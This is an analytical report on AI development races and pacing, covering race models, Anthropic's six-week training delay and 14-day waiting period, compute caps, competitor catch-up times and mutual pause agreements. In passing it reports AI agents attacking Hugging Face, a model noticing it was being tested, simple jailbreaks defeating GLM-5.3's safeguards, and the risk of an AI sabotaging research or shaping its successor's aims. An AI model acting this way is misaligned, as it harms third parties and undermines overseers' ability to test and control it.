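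They were more surprised that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. A team that knows nothing about the others lowers its chance of winning when it adds safety, but it can't tell whether this will lose it the race. A team that knows it is barely ahead can see that it will lose unless it cuts corners. This complicates the case for companies sharing details of their progress. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) calls this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI gave up closely guarded figures with no guarantee that its rivals would do the same. The race model leaves out negotiation, so it only describes what happens if rivals use the information to race.

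In the model, a single developer has a reason to abstain even if someone else will certainly build AI. When one of four equally placed teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33% in the first column, because the remaining teams feel less pressure. This calculation leaves out time, so any benefit from AI arriving later would be additional.

But all the teams in the model want the same things, so it is of little use for judging a developer that cares more about safety than its rivals. Suppose one of four teams insists on *s* = 1 while the other three stay at 0.5. Its chance of winning falls from 25% to under 2%, because caution slows it down, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 49%. The careful team would do much more good if its rivals became more careful too.

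### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on its influence over other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people.

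Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate such effects because they happen quietly and nobody directs them.

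Some of the record supports him. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which considers the company's strategy deeply flawed, says it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

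It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused. OpenAI had its own reason to accept outside evaluators in September, since its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The evidence about recruitment is Amodei's own recollection. Competition has also weakened Anthropic's own restraint. Zarkesh, who worked there from October 2024 until about August 2026, notes that the company removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

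Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz focused on this admission, arguing that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so pushes its rivals to do both. That might be worthwhile if the "top" were high enough to make AI safe, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. As he had written in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. He also noted that Anthropic doesn't have to be first to set an example. Amodei agrees, but says a company's example has less influence when it is further behind.

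Nobody has measured how much less. A rough calculation shows why it matters. A careful company lowers the total risk by joining the race if

*w* × *g* + (1 − *w*) × *h* > *m* × *t*

Here *w* is the chance that the developer builds the dangerous system first, and the risk of catastrophe is *g* percentage points lower if it does than if a rival does. If a rival is first, the developer's example lowers the risk by *h*. The developer's presence makes the system arrive *t* months sooner, and each lost month adds *m* percentage points of risk.

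Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has a 25% chance of being first and that its system would carry 4 points less risk than a rival's. Joining the race brings the system forward by 3 months, and each lost month adds half a point of risk. If the company has no influence on rivals, joining removes 1 point of risk and adds 1.5, so it should stay out. If its example also makes rivals 1 point safer, joining removes 1.75 points, so it should join. A small influence on rivals can matter as much as the company's own safety work, since a rival will probably be first. But of all these quantities, the company is least able to judge its influence on rivals impartially.

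Zarkesh's letter is mainly about that difficulty. He believes Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and thinks their sincerity is part of the problem. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. He describes Anthropic gradually moving from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to wanting to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to thinking it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

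The same belief gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the weaker its case for racing becomes. Zarkesh thinks this has hampered cooperation with OpenAI and China. His is one person's account, and it offers little evidence on cooperation. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run. His account suggests that it is useful to ask whether a company would change its plans if it learned that its rivals were as careful as it is.

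### If only the careful stop

The opposite danger, which Grace takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a campaign for restraint may remove the most careful researchers and companies and leave the work to the rest, because criticism of AI companies mostly discourages people who worry about safety. In the calculation above, *g* would then be large. The danger grows if companies automate AI research. 80,000 Hours explains that a one-month pause now gives rivals about a month, but a rival with thousands of AIs doing research around the clock could do several months' work in that time.

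A developer that stops racing can keep working on safety, though, and others can use what it learns. Grace built a spreadsheet model to show how much this can matter, with numbers that seem to favour racing. She assumed that AI nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. In the model, the opponent puts all its effort into capabilities and might misuse a victory. The more the developer invests in safety, the less likely it is to win, and at full investment it has no chance. Its safety work is only half as useful to the opponent as to itself.

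Even so, the best choice in her model is to put everything into safety, because bringing the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning the race yourself with an unsafe system. This result depends heavily on the rival getting that much safety from your research. If it ignored the research or couldn't apply it to its own models, giving up the race would do much less good. Amodei's race to the top also relies on rivals adopting Anthropic's safety techniques, so the more they do, the less he needs to keep Anthropic in front.

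A company can also offer to stop if its rivals do. In the 50% version of Grace's game, a believable offer lets both sides hold back without the less careful one going ahead alone. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is right. Amodei has moved partly towards this position. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants a law that would limit the pace of every frontier company, and says Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily.

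## How much later do dangerous capabilities arrive when a developer slows down?

How much a slowdown postpones dangerous capabilities depends heavily on what the developer delays. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His estimate is low mainly because most of the work that makes AI more capable continues while one training run waits.

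### Training, research use and release

A developer can delay training a model, using the finished model in its own research, or releasing it to the public.

Delaying training postpones the next model, but researchers can still look for better methods, run small experiments and improve the models they already have.

When a developer delays using a finished model in research, it loses the speedup the model would have provided. GPT-3 would have provided almost none. By 2026, agents were doing a good deal of the programming at AI companies, so keeping the newest one out of research also delays the next model.

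Delaying public release doesn't directly slow the developer's research, since its staff can use the model before release. For that reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count a delayed release as pacing. The delay can even leave the public less prepared, because the company may be using a model that outsiders have never seen to build its next one.

The table lists delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

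| Developer | What it delayed | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About four months, February to June | Restricted access, from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks for training aimed at release; until 28 August for its biggest run | Safety tests, then the release of GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |
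| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | Research with older models; safety and security work with the new one |

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). According to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra had turned out to be extremely good at hacking, and OpenAI wanted time to tighten its security and test the model further. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

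Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer if safety work was unsatisfactory in January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning behaviour that matches what people intend.

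Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up isolated computing clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had postponed some launches while it improved misuse detection, and had delayed full internal use of one advanced model for more testing. By the end of November, Anthropic was therefore using all three kinds of delay at once.

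### A model of AI that builds AI

Lifland's estimates come from a computer model that the AI Futures Project has developed for forecasting. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which works in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The forecast starts from METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire programming staff. An AI that can do this is an Automated Coder. The forecasters then adjust the date. It moves later if chips, money and staff grow more slowly than before, and earlier if AI is already speeding up research.
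2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. When an AI matches the best human researcher at it, the forecasters call it a Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. A SAR can automate AI research completely.
3. **Self-improvement.** AIs now do the research that improves them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise progress fizzles out until the developer gets more chips.

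The later milestone in Lifland's estimates is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He says it could automate nearly all white-collar work.

The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions and report the median. They say that only some of their numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They call the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else "very rough". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, didn't trust the model very much on when AI will automate research, and trusted it less on what happens after that.

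The forecast dates have also moved a lot. In December 2025 Lifland's median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In 2026 the medians of the project's team ranged from 2027 to 2030.

An estimate of two or three days can be meaningful even if the predicted dates are off by several years, because it is the difference between two runs of the same model, one with the delay and one without. An error that makes both dates too early or too late mostly cancels out. But an error in how much AI speeds up AI research would still affect the estimate, because the effect of most of these delays depends on it directly. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of delay than for counting days.

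### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland's two to three days of delay are about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

A simpler calculation helps to explain why the number is so small. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* treats the capability of a developer's best model as a stock that training adds to:

*growth of the stock per year = training compute per year × software efficiency*

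Software efficiency is how much a unit of compute achieves with current methods relative to 2025 methods. Both quantities on the right grow roughly exponentially, so a week of training today adds much more to the stock than a week did last year.

Suppose their product grows tenfold a year (an invented figure), and a developer stops training for six weeks while its chips and methods keep improving at the usual rate.

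| Time since training resumed | How far the developer is behind where it would have been |
|---|---|
| None | 42 days |
| 3 months | 22 days |
| 6 months | 12 days |
| 1 year | 4 days |
| 2 years | Less than half a day |

The developer never recovers the six weeks of lost training, but they become a shrinking share of the total. With fourfold growth instead of tenfold, the developer would still be ten days behind after a year. Real training happens in separate runs rather than continuously, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

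Amodei expects to lose much more than two or three days. *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, in the Russian magazine Profile, reports a footnote in which he says that smaller-scale work will recover part of the delay, but far from all of it. He also calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He seems to be thinking of Anthropic's next model and its position against competitors, while Lifland is estimating when capabilities that may be a year or more away will arrive. The same postponement could easily delay the next model by five weeks and a fully automated researcher by only three days.

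How much a six-week delay helps depends on the safeguard. If Anthropic needs until January to protect the weights of its next model, nearly all of the six weeks counts, because the delay applies to that model. For a safeguard against AI that automates research, the delay gains two or three days. Moving staff to that safeguard could easily gain more. If the extra people finish it a week sooner than planned, that week and the delay together narrow the preparation gap by nine or ten days.

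### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before its researchers use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment. He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency lengthen the period substantially.

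Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period, applied throughout the period of self-improvement, would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, assumptions he considers generous. A company that could decide for itself which models "advance the frontier" might leave many out.

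On these figures, the 14-day rule postpones dangerous capabilities longer than the six-week delay to pretraining does, because it applies to every new model and slows the research that all later models depend on.

Research doesn't stop during the wait, because staff can still use the previous model. They lose only the difference between the two:

*days lost per model = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)*

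If each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a company that waits 14 days before using a new model does only two-thirds of the work it could have done with that model in that time. It then needs almost five days to make up the rest, so it loses 28 days over six models. It would lose about eight days if each model made research only 10% faster, and 56 days if each model tripled the speed.

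A waiting period slows a developer only a little if AI isn't much help with AI research, but a lot if it is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats this as an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have little reason to object to a rule that they think would hardly slow anyone down.

The formula no longer holds if a company would otherwise finish the next model before the wait is over. Researchers then must use models that are two or more generations old, and the loss grows. This is one likely reason Lifland's delays are longer for TED-AI than for SAR, besides the additional waits that have accumulated by then.

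Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, used a more generous calculation to argue that 14 days is absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, and all progress stops during each wait, Anthropic's promise delays that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six generations may be far too many, and progress wouldn't stop, so the actual delay is probably well below 84 days. Lifland is more welcoming and thinks 14 days is useful practice, but he wants a longer wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed.

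### Four ways to set the pace

A government could slow frontier companies more firmly than they slow themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules, with numbers meant only as examples.

| Rule | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies spend all their compute on serving customers | They can stockpile training data and make models cheaper to run, ready for the restart |
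| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute serves customers, and 25% goes to safety research that the company publishes | Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak |
| Lag on models used for research | Companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk threshold | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a limit | Assessors may be wrong, or give in to pressure |

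The AI Futures Project would use a pause as a stopgap while the government prepared something better. It would then choose either the compute floors or the lag, and introduce the risk threshold last because there are hardly any competent assessors yet.

Requiring publication makes the second rule enforceable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, and a lot of research does both. But if a company has to publish everything it learns with the 25%, it pays for the compute and its competitors get the results too, so it has little reason to use that share for capabilities. The project would begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do no great harm if companies cheated, and raise it once the rules worked. With both floors fully raised, 5% of a company's compute would be left for capabilities research. The project's forecasts add another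 5% for lessons from the safety work that also help capabilities.

The lag allows faster progress than the floors at first, but slower progress later, as models get better at research. With a nine-month lag, the public would usually have a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The lag also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage the research it is helping with or train its successor to share its aims.

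Of the four, only the risk threshold would reward a company for being careful as well as slow. Under it, a company could keep working if it switched to a safer method, even one that needed ten times as much compute. The risk threshold is also the easiest for a government to abuse, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased.

By November 2026 the project preferred to limit compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay what they call the intelligence explosion (very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

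A quick calculation suggests that a year is plausible. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research before the cap, so the cap cuts that research to less than a quarter of its former size. But the company keeps buying chips. If its compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to the recent trend for training runs, capabilities research is back to its old size after about a year and then follows the same path a year late. In general,

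*delay in years = log(size of the cut) / log(yearly growth of compute)*

Halving a developer's research compute delays dangerous capabilities by six months, and cutting it to a tenth delays them by 20 months. The formula behind these figures leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so its agreement with Larsen and Dean's estimate is partly luck.

A cut of this kind delays progress once, whereas a limit on the growth of compute keeps adding to the delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and that the experiments needed to find better algorithms also take compute. Both compute and the time horizon have been growing at steady rates. On these assumptions, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. A horizon that doubled every four months would then double every eight, and each year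 under the limit would add six months to the delay. The paper's assumptions rule out AI that improves itself quickly without more chips. If that turns out to be possible, limits on compute growth will delay progress less.

### What piles up during a pause

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival, he reasoned, would mean a smaller overhang of unused chips, so nobody could suddenly make AGI much stronger. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, used the same concern to argue against a pause. She said that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, and that companies would train far larger models as soon as it ended, so the world would lose the chance to learn from the models in between.

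How strong the objection is depends on what happens to the supply of chips. Suppose the largest possible training run normally grows fourfold a year, and a government forbids larger runs for twelve months. Without the pause, somebody would do a run four times today's size at the end of those twelve months. Leaving aside the time that training takes, the pause changes the date as follows:

| Supply of chips during the pause | Largest possible run when the pause ends | Delay to the fourfold run | Pass-through |
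|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold, as before | 4 times today's | None | 0% |
| Doubles | 2 times today's | 6 months | 50% |
| Stays the same | Same as today's | 12 months | 100% |

In the top row, the pause holds AI at today's level for a year, and then a year's progress comes all at once. The fourfold run still comes no earlier than it would have without a pause. A pause can do harm through overhang alone only if the sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year, or if the pause produces something that speeds up later work. A pause could speed up later work because researchers who are short of compute look harder for efficient methods, and those methods may work even better once compute is plentiful again.

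Catching up completely is also difficult. Researchers learn which ideas work at large scale by testing them at that scale, so a year without large training runs leaves them with a backlog of untested ideas.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit, and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. The table is about the second condition. A pause makes chips less valuable to AI companies, so they will probably buy fewer. But the AI Futures Project wants companies to keep serving paying customers during a pause, which gives them a reason to buy more chips and the money to do it. Its version of a pause therefore belongs nearer the top row than the bottom.

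The project accepts that this is a danger for long international agreements, which it says would leave "dry tinder". Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the chips themselves. It worries less about a pause in one country, because progress in other countries would probably end the pause within about a year.

Governments can avoid the first condition by easing limits gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) recommends a cap that rises over time or a tax with an adjustable rate. A complete pause that ends before the dangerous period begins might leave people with less time during that period. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks stopping AI and restarting it from a worse position would be a blunder, but he is open to choosing how fast it advances.

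Altman's argument depended on chips being scarce, and OpenAI has since spent heavily to make them plentiful. Overhang is a weak objection to the delays of 2026, though it remains a good one to a long pause with a fixed end date. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year adds about 17% in six weeks, and most of Anthropic's chips were in use for other work in the meantime.

### Can outsiders check?

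Every estimate so far assumes that the developer does what it says. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the training begin. The blog does accept that some part of the schedule changed. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

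The 14-day wait is harder to check. It exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. In his essay, Amodei doesn't commit the company to logging which jobs use the new model or to publishing such a log. That weakens the promise as an example, because competitors have less reason to wait if they can't tell whether Anthropic is waiting.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares monitoring AI development with arms control. The 1963 test-ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but it did not ban underground tests. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

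The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside a company, with access like an employee's, could enforce any of the project's rules within one country, and that protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. But the auditors would need to see all of the company's compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this applies even to a rule about when a company may use a new model internally, because the company could break the rule on unmonitored chips. He wants companies to report regularly how much compute they use for each purpose, and auditors to verify the reports.

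Outside evaluators still don't have full access of this kind. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise to them, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, and the company still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate of a 1.3 to 3 times speed-up is too coarse to detect a 14-day wait, so an auditor would have to check the logs of what each model was used for.

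## How long does a delay last before competitors catch up?

Even if outsiders could verify that a developer had slowed down, the slowdown would delay a dangerous capability only until somebody else developed it. How long that takes depends on the developer's lead (how many months behind a follower is) and the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped). Catch-up time can be much longer than the lead, because followers learn from leaders and would have nothing new to learn from one that had stopped.

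### Present leads

On Epoch AI's index, one American company's lead over another usually lasts only weeks, so if only one company stops, it can expect a rival to pass it fairly soon.

If all the American companies stopped, the closest followers would be Chinese. Several Chinese developers release open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how good such models are at hacking and looks for earlier closed models that did about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks such as reverse engineering. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released seven months before it. One of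 these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is less confident in the results from the simulated networks because it used only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Estimates of the lag that cover more than hacking tend to be longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June, Nickel and Miller (2026) reported estimates in *'It's a hurricane warning'* that China would have a model comparable to Claude Mythos within six to 12 months at most. The AI Futures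 Project judges that the leader is four to eight months ahead. The economist Gan (2026) uses that figure in a model of international agreements in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

If time horizons double every four months, a lead of 4 to 8 months means the leader's horizon is two to four times as long as the follower's. But AISI and CAISI can only compare models that developers have made available. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer. Chinese companies can hold models back too, though Z.ai said it would delay the weights of GLM-5.2's successor by only two weeks, for safety tests and security work.

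### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's four-month delay to the general release of Claude Mythos, from February to June 2026, shows what a company can gain by restricting a release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the model. Anthropic announced the model and this arrangement, Project Glasswing, in April.

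*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A vulnerability remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it, so this number overstates how much safer the software became. The announcement also alarmed the US government. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how an administration that had favoured light regulation changed course, with an executive order of 2 June that set up federal screening of selected frontier models.

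AISI dates the big jumps in hacking ability of both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI had therefore caught up on this measure about two months after Anthropic first had Mythos. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic could not have prevented the capability from emerging by staying silent.

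But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and block misuse. Defenders had more to fear from the first comparable model that attackers could run on their own computers. Fasano and colleagues think this was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability) by itself. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

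Anthropic lobbies for restrictions on Chinese AI, so it has some interest in making GLM-5.3 sound dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at cyber tasks, and Z.ai's own results are fairly similar. By those results, Z.ai had caught up at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on one test of finding vulnerabilities, just ahead of Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, at 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

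Defenders had about five months, counting from April, before GLM-5.3. That is within AISI's usual range of 4 to 7 months, though AISI had warned that the range might not apply to a jump this large, so there is little sign that the restriction slowed Z.ai down. The restriction's main benefit was that defenders could start work before attackers had a similar tool. In the preparation gap's notation, *p* was probably small, but *r* was negative because the safeguards were ready sooner.

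Amodei says of the decision, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Anthropic could still use Mythos in its own research, so the loss was mostly commercial. OpenAI matched Mythos's hacking ability in April, so Anthropic gave up about two months in which it could have sold the only model with that ability.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A follower can advance by doing its own research or through what economists call diffusion, which is learning from the leader. It may read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or see from a product that some expensive method works. It may also train its own model on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's model weights.

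In Gan's model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month if the leader has halted. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

*catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ*

*catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u*

A follower that learns nothing from the leader has *u* = 0. The second formula then approaches 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If the follower instead gets about 80% of its progress from the leader, *u* is about 4 and it takes 12 months to catch up, twice the lead. It closes about two and a half months of the gap in the first three months, but less than one month of it in the last three, because little is left to copy.

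Nobody has measured the 80% share. Gan calculated how much diffusion would make two of the AI Futures Project's judgments consistent, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. If catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. One reason to suspect a lower share is that DeepSeek published the main algorithm behind R1, its reasoning model, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. If the share is about 40%, a follower six months behind would catch up in less than eight months.

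A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. In the simple version of the model, the gap shrinks, but the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the leader could stay ahead using less than 1% of its compute for capabilities research.

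That estimate depends heavily on diffusion being so important. But if the follower's own research instead goes at half the leader's speed, the same formula gives 12.5%, still below the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose. On these assumptions, American companies could slow down a great deal before China overtook them, although they would have less time to respond if they later stopped altogether.

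It also matters when the leader slows down. Gan compares several domestic rules while a foreign follower races ahead with less safety research:

| Rule in the leading country | Chance of a catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| No rule, both countries race | 80% |
| Compute floors, with 5% for capabilities research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |

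The lag and the risk ceiling slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are strongest, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous time. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. The percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's guess that full-speed development in one country has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the ranking of the three rules matters more than the exact figures. That ranking gives a government with a close foreign rival a good reason to prefer compute floors.

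A government can also slow the follower down. If catching up would otherwise take 12 months, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add about a month and a half, and halving diffusion would add almost three months. These are fairly small gains for large interventions, and Gan doesn't estimate how difficult the interventions would be.

### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind by being careful, but each might cheat. An honest country needs enough time to discover a secret project and restart its own before the other side gets ahead. The 2015 nuclear agreement was similarly meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries could respond if Iran broke it.

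The longer an AI pause lasts, the less time there is to respond if the country that is behind cheats, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later can go faster. Under that assumption, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two years.

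To see how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each country a score for each outcome. It gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time. A country that keeps pausing while the other cheats gets 0.6. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An honest country that discovers cheating in time restarts its programme, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheat also ends up with 1.0.
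2. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of discovery is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
3. Inspectors have to reach that 32% before the cheat catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, they need more intensive monitoring, which costs more.
4. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, this is enough only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months.
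5. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause. After that, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth.

Even while the agreement holds, a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. The monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a secret project would have to pay for much more monitoring.

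The end date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
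| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Safety research helps by making a joint pause less risky and so more valuable to both sides. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. The 31.8 months in the third row is not a breakdown, because by that point too little of the pause remains for a side that cheats to catch up.

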